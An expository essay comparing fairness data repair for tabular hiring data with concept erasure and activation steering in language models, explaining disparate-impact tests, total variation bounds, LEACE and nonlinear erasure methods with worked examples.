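# Fairness data repair as a precedent for editing the internal representations of neural networks

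## Data repair and representation editing: what they are and why they are compared

Data repair methods, which come from research on fairness in machine learning, change a dataset so that nobody can infer a protected attribute from the rest of the data. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should not depend. Representation editing similarly changes the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, either so that nobody can infer a property such as gender from them or so that the output shows less of a property such as toxicity. Computer scientists developed data repair for tables of job applicants and borrowers, and work on language models now uses much of the same mathematics.

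A company might use records of past applicants to train a program that screens job applications. Each applicant has a row, with columns for sex, education, experience, the words of the résumé, and whether the company called the applicant back. If past recruiters favored men, a program that learns to imitate them will favor men too. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the column for sex, a remedy usually called "fairness through unawareness", fails because other columns encode sex indirectly. Such columns are called proxies.

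Proxies can reveal a person's gender even after the obvious signs of it are deleted. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms. Men and women often have different careers, so they first paired each man with a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. Then they deleted names, email addresses and links, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies. They used what was left to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Given one man's résumé and one woman's, it could still tell which was which about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. "Forklift" and "sergeant" pointed to men, while "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) pointed to women. Some words that few people would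 think to delete were also informative, such as "collaboratively", which pointed to women.

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found an even less visible proxy. They had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired with the same 40 names, so that only the name differed. After they removed the names and neutralized the gendered job titles, a classifier could still recover the sex of the name with 67 to 88 percent accuracy for the three models in their main comparison. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The résumés held almost no trace of whether the name was German or Turkish. How easily an attribute can be recovered from a dataset therefore depends on the attribute and has to be measured.

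If the company deleted every column and word that indicated an applicant's sex, the screening program would have little information left to use, because many of these proxies are also relevant to the job. A degree, for example, may be more common among men and still matter for the work.

### Changing the other columns

Data repair keeps a dataset's columns and changes the values in them. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) set out the idea in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, using hiring as their running example. Disparate impact is the US legal term for a neutral-looking practice with markedly worse results for one group. They split a dataset into the protected attribute, the remaining attributes, and the outcome to predict, such as "will hire". Repair changes only the remaining attributes and leaves the outcomes as they were, so that a program trained on the repaired data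 can still learn something about who got the job.

Repair acts on the group-conditional distribution, which is a feature's distribution among cases that share one value of the attribute. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A score of 700 would therefore almost certainly belong to a woman.

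Two functions describe the repair. A group's cumulative distribution function takes a score and returns the share of the group at or below it, which is the score's rank. The quantile function does the reverse, turning a rank into a score. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their own group's average, so they have the same rank. Repair gives both of them a new score of 625, and it matches men and women at every other rank in the same way. Afterwards, both groups' scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A score now gives no information about sex, and the order of applicants within each sex is unchanged. The common distribution in this example lies halfway between the two groups' distributions. The general rule for choosing it comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving the scores as little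 as possible overall.

The benefit shows up in the decisions. A decision rule satisfies demographic parity, in the definition that Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, use, when it gives each outcome at the same rate in every group:

Pr(callback | man) = Pr(callback | woman)

If the repaired columns have the same joint distribution for men and women, any rule that uses only those columns must satisfy demographic parity, whatever it predicts. This makes repair attractive to an outside auditor, who can check the data without inspecting the program.

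Demographic parity is a limited idea of fairness, though. A company could call back a fifth of the men who apply, chosen carefully, and a fifth of the women, chosen at random, and still satisfy it. Repair that aims at equal rates has the same weakness.

### Where repair sits among fairness methods

Fairness researchers usually sort their methods by when they intervene. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the three standard categories. Pre-processing, which includes data repair, changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes to the quantity that training minimizes. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

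After pre-processing, the company can train whatever program it likes. In-processing can reach a better compromise between fairness and accuracy because it optimizes them together, but it requires access to the training process. Post-processing works even on a program that nobody can inspect, but it openly treats the groups differently.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting methods that reduce bias, also lists intra-processing, which changes a trained model at the time of use without further training. The other three categories don't quite describe such changes. Most of the language model editing discussed below is intra-processing.

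### What there is to edit in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given a résumé, it first splits the text into words and word fragments and assigns each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer takes the vectors for all positions in the text, mixes information between positions, multiplies by numbers fixed during training, and outputs a new vector for every position. The vector computed at one layer for one position is called a hidden state, and it commonly has hundreds or thousands of entries. The model uses the hidden state at the end of the text, after the last layer, to compute a probability for each possible next word.

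If we run ten thousand résumés through the model and record one hidden state for each, we get a table much like the company's, but its columns have no names. No one can look at the three-hundredth number in a row and say that it stands for experience or for sex.

A concept is a property of the input or output, such as gender or toxicity, that hidden states may encode. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a yes-or-no label on a text, such as whether it is toxic. To find out whether hidden states encode a concept, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from hidden states. For example, they might record a model's hidden states for short biographies of people whose gender they know, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts gender better than a constant guess, the hidden states carry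 information about gender. Parasurama and Sedoc ran the same experiment with the words of résumés in place of hidden states.

Proxies matter here as well, because a model can infer what a text doesn't state. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, test this by adding a line to anonymized résumés that lists membership in a college's alumni network. The college is either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They concede that a college name may also signal prestige or region, but removing applicants' names would still leave that line in place.

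### Erasing a concept and steering a model

Concept erasure changes hidden states so that they no longer reveal a concept. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) states two aims, to make the concept unpredictable and to preserve as much as possible of everything unrelated to it. The second aim is needed because, as Singh and colleagues point out, setting every hidden state to zero defeats every probe but also destroys the unrelated content. Erasure methods are therefore designed to make the smallest change that achieves guardedness, meaning that no probe of a specified kind can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

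At each layer, Karvonen and Marks average the hidden states for each of two groups, such as texts about men and texts about women. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction. They find the point on this direction midway between the two averages, then shift every new hidden state along the direction until its position matches that midpoint. The SAT repair also brought both groups to the middle, but Feldman and colleagues' method requires each applicant's sex to look up a rank. The midpoint edit needs group labels only to find the direction, and then applies the same formula to every later applicant.

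Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs so that the output shows more or less of a concept. Singh and colleagues use toxic text to explain how this differs from erasing the concept. Erasing toxicity from the hidden states may leave the model unable to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and could even make it write toxic text more often. A developer wants the model to write only harmless text, so a steering edit leaves the non-toxic hidden states unchanged and moves the toxic ones to where the non-toxic ones are. The most common version adds one fixed vector, the difference of means, which runs from the average hidden state of one class to that of the other.

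Researchers have also tested steering in hiring experiments. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), language models judge 111 résumés for an information technology job, with names that signal race and gender. The researchers shift the models' hidden states up or down along a vector for expertise and observe the effect on hiring decisions.

The parts of the two procedures correspond roughly as follows.

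| Data repair | Representation editing |
|---|---|
| A row for each applicant | A hidden state for each position in a text |
| Named columns, such as years of experience | Unnamed entries of a vector |
| Protected attribute | Concept |
| Classifier that predicts the protected attribute | Probe |
| Program that makes the hiring decision | The remaining layers of the model |
| Moving all groups to a common distribution | Concept erasure |
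| Moving one group to match another | Activation steering |

### The link in the literature

Language-model researchers have drawn this comparison themselves. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) begins its survey of earlier work on steering representations with "feature or data repair for fairness". It cites Feldman and colleagues and two papers from 2019, James Johndrow and Kristian Lum's on an algorithm for removing sensitive information and Paula Gordaliza and colleagues' on fairness through optimal transport. It then cites *Representation Surgery*, with which it shares an author, Shauli Ravfogel. Simai and colleagues present this lineage in two sentences and do not argue for it, but it shows that some researchers who build steering methods regard repair as a precursor.

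Sharma and colleagues go further and treat data repair and representation editing as one problem. Their method looks for the nearest "ideal" distribution, on which the most accurate classifier is also exactly fair, and they apply it to both ordinary data and the hidden states of a language model. They place their approach closest to fair pre-processing, but they reject full repair. They argue that requiring every later classifier to be fair would mean making the groups' distributions nearly identical, a demand they call absurd. They therefore require fairness only from the most accurate classifier. Their objection also applies to editing hidden states when full repair is the model.

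Researchers also apply representation editing to fairness. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) presents concept erasure as a prominent route to fairness in machine learning and tests a new erasure method on tabular data as well as on text and images.

### What would make repair a good precedent

A shared ancestry does not show that lessons carry over. For that, repair has to pass three tests.

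Data repair and representation editing appear to work on the same mathematical object, as the comparison requires. Each has a set of vectors, a label that divides them into groups, and a map that brings the groups together while changing the vectors little. But Feldman and colleagues repair one ordered column at a time, while a concept in a hidden state may lie along a direction that combines thousands of unnamed columns. The aims can also differ, because everyone prefers non-toxic text to toxic text, but nobody wants a repair for gender to make all applicants' data look like men's.

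The guarantees of data repair may also not carry over to hidden states. Repair's guarantee covers every later decision rule, provided the rule receives only the repaired columns. Editing one hidden state leaves those at other positions in the text unchanged, and later layers can draw on them. The training order also differs, because the company repairs its data before training its program, while a language model's later layers were trained on unedited hidden states. Mogharabin and colleagues raise this problem for erasure in general, noting that the part of the model that uses an edited representation no longer matches what it receives. A developer may therefore learn little about what the model will write from a proof that no probe can find the concept.

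The last test is whether edited language models fail in the same ways as repaired data. Much of a precedent's value lies in its warnings, and fairness researchers have had more than a decade to learn the drawbacks of repair, when it stops working and what lawyers object to. Developers can use those findings to anticipate problems if the failures are similar. But the fairness literature will be a poor guide, even where the formulas agree, if edited models mostly fail in ways that a table of applicants cannot, such as by producing garbled sentences.

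## When an attribute counts as removed

An auditor can test whether a dataset still reveals sex by comparing how often a program selects men and women, or by trying to guess sex from the remaining columns. Feldman and colleagues proved that the two tests are closely linked, and later work related both to the distance between the groups' distributions. Nobody can measure that distance reliably for hidden states with thousands of entries, so researchers who edit language models have mostly used weaker standards.

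### Selection rates and prediction errors

The test of decisions uses the ratio of selection rates, with the lower rate on top:

ratio = Pr(callback | woman) / Pr(callback | man)

Feldman and colleagues count a ratio of 0.8 or less as disparate impact. If a company calls back 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. They take the threshold from the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination. The Supreme Court, however, has resisted any rigid formula.

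The test of predictions uses the balanced error rate. A predictor guesses each applicant's sex from the other columns, and its error rates on women and on men count equally:

balanced error rate = ½ × [Pr(guess "man" | woman) + Pr(guess "woman" | man)]

Feldman and colleagues call a dataset ε-fair if every possible predictor of the protected attribute has a balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on each group, above ε. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. If nine applicants in ten are men, a program that always guesses "man" is right 90 percent of the time without using any information about the applicants. Its balanced error rate is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

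The tests are linked because any hiring rule can be used to predict sex, by guessing "man" for everyone it calls back and "woman" for everyone else. If the callback rates are 0.3 for women and 0.5 for men, this predictor is wrong about the 30 percent of women who got a callback and the 50 percent of men who did not. Its balanced error rate is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4, so the unequal callbacks reveal some information about sex.

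The general case takes three lines. Write a for the women's rate and b for the men's.

- The balanced error rate of the trick predictor is (a + 1 − b)/2, which equals 1/2 − (b − a)/2.
- A ratio of 0.8 or less means that b is at least 1.25a, so the gap b − a is at least a/4.
- The balanced error rate is therefore at most 1/2 − a/8.

For a = 0.3 the threshold is 1/2 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625, and the example's 0.4 is below it, as it must be. The converse also holds. If a predictor of sex labels a share a of women as men and has a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − a/8, a company that called back everyone the predictor labeled "man" would have a ratio of 0.8 or less. A predictable attribute thus makes disparate impact possible, although a company's actual rule may be nothing like this one.

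### Certifying a dataset

Feldman and colleagues turn the link into a test that an outside auditor can run. The auditor trains a classifier to predict sex from the other columns, weighting the two groups so that errors on each count equally, and records its balanced error rate. They then estimate β, the share of women selected, and compute the threshold 1/2 − β/8. The dataset passes if the classifier's error rate is above the threshold. With β = 0.3, an error rate of 0.47 would pass and 0.45 would fail. An auditor who is unsure of β can use its lowest plausible value, which makes the test stricter.

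The certificate is valid only if no predictor could do better than the auditor's classifier. If the best possible predictor would reach a balanced error rate of 0.40 but the auditor's classifier reaches only 0.47, the dataset passes when it should fail. Minimizing this error rate exactly is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers, so Feldman and colleagues minimize an easier substitute. They still see an advantage in relying on a classifier. Better learning algorithms can discriminate through subtler proxies, but auditors can use the same algorithms to detect those proxies.

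Feldman and colleagues tried the procedure on records of 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, 1,000 German credit applicants and 48,842 people in a US income dataset. They tested each dataset in its original form and in 20 repaired versions, using three common types of classifier to make the decisions. No dataset that passed had a ratio far below 0.8. A few were slightly below, which they attributed to error in estimating β. This is reasonable evidence for ordinary classifiers, but the experiments didn't include a classifier built to discriminate.

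Another gap matters more for language models. The threshold depends on β, so a certificate computed for one selection rate does not cover a more selective rule. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 0.47 and the dataset passes with β = 0.3. A company could still call back 10 percent of women and 16 percent of men. That rule has a balanced error rate of exactly 0.47, and the ratio of the two callback rates is 0.625. Feldman and colleagues note that the bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero, and that a company might exploit this by interviewing many women and hiring few of them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

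### Total variation and rare outcomes

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) restates the result so that it depends only on the data. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event here is a set of possible applicants, such as everyone with a degree and at least five years of experience.

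Every yes-or-no hiring rule picks out such a set. The women's callback rate is the probability of the set among women, and the men's is its probability among men. The gap between the rates can therefore never exceed the total variation distance, which we can write as TV, and the best predictor of sex uses the set where the gap is largest. Since the balanced error rate is 1/2 minus half the gap, it follows that

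lowest balanced error rate = (1 − TV)/2

The same reasoning limits how unequal the selection rates can be. If the disadvantaged group's rate is a, the other group's rate is at most a + TV, so

ratio ≥ a/(a + TV) = 1/(1 + TV/a)

Del Barrio and colleagues write this bound with a strict inequality, but the two sides are equal when TV is zero. The right-hand side is at least 0.8 exactly when TV is at most a/4, a quarter of the disadvantaged group's selection rate. Any rule that meets this condition therefore has a ratio of at least 0.8.

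| Disadvantaged group's rate | Largest TV that assures a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest balanced error rate at that TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.4625 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.499875 |

The last row is the relevant one for harmful outputs, which are usually rare. Suppose a language model writes an insult in response to one in a thousand prompts about one group. Being "selected" here means being insulted, so the model treats the group with the lower rate better. Suppose also that a developer edits the hidden states until the total variation distance between the groups is only 0.01, and that the rest of the model uses only those hidden states. The best possible probe then has a balanced error rate of 0.495, which most people would call chance. But the model could insult the other group in 11 of every thousand responses, eleven times as often.

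The difference is still at most one percentage point. That would be a strong guarantee for a common outcome such as a callback, but it barely limits the ratio of the two rates when the outcome is rare.

Probes are also poorly suited to checking the last row of the table. A probe that errs about half the time on each group would need roughly 32 million test cases per group for an advantage of 0.000125 over chance to reach two standard errors. By counting insults directly, a developer could distinguish a rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00125 at the same threshold with about 144,000 responses per group. For rare harms, examining outputs takes far fewer samples than certifying hidden states.

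### Guardedness against linear probes

Del Barrio and colleagues call total variation the natural distance for fairness but find it hard to compute even for ordinary data. It is harder still for hidden states, because in a sample of a few thousand vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of entries, practically no two are alike. A sufficiently flexible classifier can therefore separate any two groups in the sample perfectly. For this reason, researchers who erase concepts usually require only that probes of a limited kind cannot recover the concept from the hidden states.

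Tests of removal usually consider only linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant. A loss function penalizes scores that do not fit the true label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say in *LEACE* that hidden states linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of their penalties. The losses used in logistic regression and least squares are both convex.

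This definition covers infinitely many probes and losses, but Belrose and colleagues proved that it holds exactly when every class has the same average hidden state, which is much easier to check.

Equal class averages imply guardedness. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score for the class's average hidden state, so if those averages are equal, the average score is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss of that average score. Always giving that score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

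The converse holds because a linear probe can use any difference between the class means to lower its loss. If the probe starts from the best constant score and adds a tiny weight along the difference of means, the average scores of the two classes move slightly apart in the right direction, and the logistic loss falls. The constant score can therefore be the best linear probe only if the difference is zero.

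### What equal averages leave open

Equal averages are a much weaker condition than equal distributions. Belrose and colleagues show that equal averages give every linear predictor "statistical parity", meaning that its average score is the same across groups. But decisions usually depend on a cut-off. Suppose every woman scores 0, while half the men score −1 and half score 1. Both groups average 0, so the scores are linearly guarded, but a company that calls back everyone above 0.5 selects half the men and no women, making the ratio of women's selection rate to men's zero.

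A guarantee about decisions needs a definition of removal based on accuracy, which *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) provides. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can predict the concept with accuracy more than ε above one half. The paper proves that, for any yes-or-no linear classifier, the differences between the groups' "yes" rates and "no" rates then add up to at most 4ε. The fairness argument gives the same bound. With equal groups, an accuracy of 1/2 + ε is a balanced error rate of 1/2 − ε, so the selection rates can differ by at most 2ε, and the "yes" and "no" differences together come to at most 4ε. However, the result for hidden states covers only linear classifiers, while the total variation identity covers all classifiers.

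Even that protection can fail if the later classifier has more than two possible answers. Ravfogel and colleagues describe hidden states that form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the concept is present in two opposite quadrants and absent in the other two, the class averages can coincide at the center, and then no linear probe can detect the concept. But a linear classifier with four possible answers can still identify the quadrant, which reveals whether the concept is present.

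They tested this on short biographies, using hidden states from BERT, a 2018 language model common in such experiments. After erasing gender with an earlier linear method, they deliberately trained classifiers to leak it. Classifiers with four to eight possible answers recovered gender perfectly. Ordinary classifiers, which are not trained to leak, may reveal much less, and those that chose between two professions did leak considerably less than the worst case. The finding still undermines some researchers' argument that a language model's final layer cannot recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is itself linear. That layer chooses among all possible next words, so it has far more than eight possible answers.

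### From INLP to LEACE

Early methods tried to achieve linear guardedness by trial and error. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe until none does better than chance. Each round can delete useful content along with the concept. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than a constant guess.

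LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes straight to the condition that the class averages be equal. It works in three steps.

1. It subtracts the overall average from each hidden state and then whitens the result, which means rotating and stretching the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
2. It finds the directions along which the class averages differ and removes each vector's component along them. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction.
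3. It reverses the whitening and adds the overall average back.

As a formula, a hidden state x becomes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W is the whitening matrix, P picks out the component along the concept's directions, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Belrose and colleagues proved that, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this edit achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. For the 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions.

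Whitening keeps the change small. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four points with two entries each. The first entry is unrelated to the concept. The second equals the first plus 1 if the concept is present, and the first minus 1 if it is absent.

| Concept | Original | Second entry set to 0 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Absent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
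| Present | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Absent | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting the second entry to zero makes them equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead uses the correlation between the entries to rebuild the part of the second entry that doesn't depend on the class from the first entry, and its average squared change is 1. In this example the two classes end up with identical distributions, but in general LEACE equalizes only the averages, and the classes can still differ in spread and shape.

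Like Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit, LEACE needs labels only for the data used to fit it. Belrose and colleagues also derive a version for when the label is always available. This version shifts each class so that its average equals the overall average, and it makes even smaller changes than LEACE does.

After LEACE edited BERT's hidden states for the biographies, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Among people in the same profession, the classifier identified that profession correctly more often for one gender than for the other. This gap, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited hidden states, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness held in both cases, so a developer cannot predict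 from it alone how unequal the eventual decisions will be.

A concept can also reappear in later layers, because they are not linear. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the next layer's input. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. The model evidently relied on linear information about parts of speech, but the experiment doesn't show whether such information remained available to it in a nonlinear form.

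### Clusters after debiasing

The best-known warning about linear methods, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), is older than both INLP and LEACE. It studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. A common measure of a word's gender bias was its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One debiasing method set that position to zero for every word except those gendered by definition. Another trained new vectors to put most gender information in the last entry of each vector, which users could then drop.

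Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words, as measured by the original vectors, and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters by closeness alone. For the method that zeroed the gender direction, the clusters matched the original bias of 92.5 percent of the words, down from 99.9 percent before debiasing. For the method that retrained the vectors, the match was 85.6 percent, down from 100 percent.

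They then trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias with 88.88 percent accuracy after zeroing and 96.53 percent after retraining, compared with more than 98 percent without debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly female words but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The debiased vectors in this experiment were almost certainly never linearly guarded. The clustering algorithm divides the vectors with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have separated the words at least as well as the clusters did. The result therefore doesn't prove that linear erasure fails against nonlinear probes, although people sometimes read it that way. Both debiasing methods relied on a gender direction chosen in advance from pairs such as "he" and "she", whereas LEACE finds its direction from labels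 for the concept it has to erase. Applied to these words with their original bias as the label, LEACE would have equalized the groups' averages, though some clusters might still have survived. The experiment is best read as a warning against assuming that removing one visible sign of an attribute removes the attribute itself, which is the mistake fairness through unawareness makes when it deletes a column.

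### Nonlinear erasure

Blocking every nonlinear probe requires the hidden states to be statistically independent of the concept, which means the total variation distance between the groups must be zero. Full repair requires the same of data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that meeting this standard without destroying other content requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In their worst case, the hidden state contains the concept in encrypted form, and even finding the information would be infeasible.

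Several groups have tried to get close in practice. Antoine Saillenfest, who also wrote *MUtE*, and Pirmin Lemberger proposed density matching in 2025. According to Simai and colleagues, it aligns the distributions of hidden states across groups, which makes it the most similar of these methods to data repair. Obliviator, which Ramin Akbari, Milad Afshari and Vishnu Boddeti published in 2026, instead reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the hidden states and the concept. The measure, HSIC, reflects whether cases with similar hidden states also tend to share a label. With a suitable definition of similarity, its value for a whole population is zero only if the hidden states and the concept are independent. Simai and colleagues, who are presenting a competing method, describe Obliviator as the previous state of the art but say that neither method guarantees complete erasure.

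Their own method, from October 2026, trains two small networks. An encoder turns the hidden state x into an erased version z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. Training minimizes the decoder's error plus a penalty for dependence between z and c, measured by HSIC. The penalty pushes the concept out of z. The decoder's error keeps everything else in, because the decoder receives the concept separately but can get the rest only from z.

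The theorem behind this design assumes that some fixed process produces each hidden state from the concept C and the remaining content U, and that one can recover both from the hidden state. It also assumes that U is independent of C. If z is independent of C and the decoder rebuilds every hidden state perfectly, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

H is entropy, the average amount of information in a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount of information two variables share. So the erased version keeps all of the remaining content, and nothing else computed from the hidden state could keep more while staying independent of the concept.

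The proof assumes that z is independent of the concept C. The information z shares with the hidden state X is then H(X | C) minus the uncertainty about X that remains once z and C are known. If X can be rebuilt perfectly from z and C, that uncertainty is zero, so the shared information equals H(X | C). This equals H(U), because X and U determine each other once C is fixed.

The theorem assumes that z is independent of the concept, so it does not prove that the concept is gone, although the name "perfect nonlinear guardedness" could suggest that it does. It shows that if the decoder is also perfect, there is no unnecessary loss. Simai and colleagues, who named the result, state that they have not proved that training reaches either condition. The theorem also covers only discrete variables, while real hidden states are continuous.

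The assumption about U is strong. In a set of biographies, U would have to include each person's profession, and the share of women differs between professions. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the remaining content is entangled with the concept, no method can erase the concept completely and keep all of that content.

They tested what happens when the assumption is broken, using artificial data in which the content was three random numbers and the concept had four values that depended on the first number. They varied the strength of this dependence. A nonlinear probe for the concept stayed near its chance level of 25 percent at every strength. The first number became gradually harder to recover from z as the dependence grew, while the other two remained almost perfectly recoverable.

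They also erased gender from real hidden states for biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender and profession from the edited states. The table gives a range for Obliviator, from its version without profession labels to its version with them. Simai and colleagues' method does not use these labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
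|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues treat 56 percent as roughly chance for these biographies because the genders are not equally common. Their method is an advance because it keeps considerably more information about profession at a similar level of erasure. The LLaMA result, though, is clearly above chance. If the two groups were equally large, a probe with 63 percent accuracy would have a balanced error rate of 0.37, and the total variation distance would be at least 0.26. That is more than a quarter of any possible selection rate, so the data could not guarantee a ratio of 0.8 for any outcome.

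### What a failed probe shows

A successful probe proves that information about the attribute remains, apart from sampling error. If some probe has a balanced error rate of 0.3, the lowest possible rate is no higher than that, and the total variation distance is at least 0.4. A failed probe puts no upper limit on the distance, since a better one might succeed. Feldman and colleagues' certificate has the same weakness when the auditor's predictor is not the best possible. Concept erasure makes the problem worse, because a method designed to defeat one kind of probe will look good when tested with that kind of probe.

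He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fully trained linear probe scores exactly at chance by construction on the data used to fit LEACE. This result confirms that the software works but gives no information about new cases. Testing a linear probe on fresh data is more informative, but the result applies only to that probe. The groups' averages will not match exactly in a new sample, and a nonlinear probe may find what a linear one misses.

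They also show that a probe can fail on a whole population but succeed within parts of it. Their example is a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier invasive treatment.

In an invented example, 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of patients without a tube. After erasure, each patient's vector amounts to a single score, which a collapsed lung raises by 1 and a tube lowers by 0.6. Patients with a tube average 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and patients without a tube also average 0.2, so the tube is linearly guarded. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube score 0.4 and those without a tube score 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube.

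He and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. In all four models, information about the erased attribute remained among photographs that shared the other attribute. The stronger the association between the two attributes, the more the results of the overall test and the test within groups differed. On the chest X-rays, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe applied to the erased vectors predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have. An auditor could easily take the probe's result for success.

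Their remedy is a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. In the invented example, it would remove the −0.6, leaving an average of 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for patients without one. A linear probe on the whole population would then detect the tube again, but only through its correlation with the diagnosis. An employer who wants to erase sex from résumés must likewise choose whether to hide it among all applicants or among applicants for the same kind of job.

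## Full repair: moving every group to a common distribution

Full repair gives all groups one common distribution, so that no predictor can tell them apart. The calculation is easy for one numerical feature but much harder for several, and a hidden state can have thousands of entries.

### Repairing one feature

As in the SAT example, the repair of one feature gives each person the value at their own rank in the target, the distribution that all groups will share. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the person's group and Q is the target's quantile function, a value x becomes

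repaired x = Q(F(x))

The man with 500 and the woman with 750 both receive 625. Feldman and colleagues put them at the 95th percentile of their groups, but they are near the 98th if the scores follow a normal distribution.

For normal distributions the whole repair is a straight line, as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows. With the example's averages and standard deviations, the two lines are:

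- men: 475 + 1.5 × (x − 400)
- women: 475 + 0.75 × (x − 550)

The repair widens the gaps between men by half and narrows the gaps between women by a quarter. It preserves each person's rank within their own group, which Feldman and colleagues value because it appears to let an employer keep choosing stronger applicants over weaker ones. But it can reverse the order of people from different groups. A woman with 600 starts 100 points ahead of a man with 500, and after the repair she has 512.5 and he has 625.

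### Choosing the common distribution

Any target distribution hides the attribute if every group moves to it. Giving everyone a score of 475 would work but make the scores useless, so researchers look for a target that requires only small changes to the scores.

Feldman and colleagues use the median of the groups' values at each rank as the target. They prove that the resulting distribution has the smallest total Wasserstein distance to the groups' distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other. With only two groups, any value between the two groups' values gives the same total distance, so choosing the midpoint, 625, is a convention.

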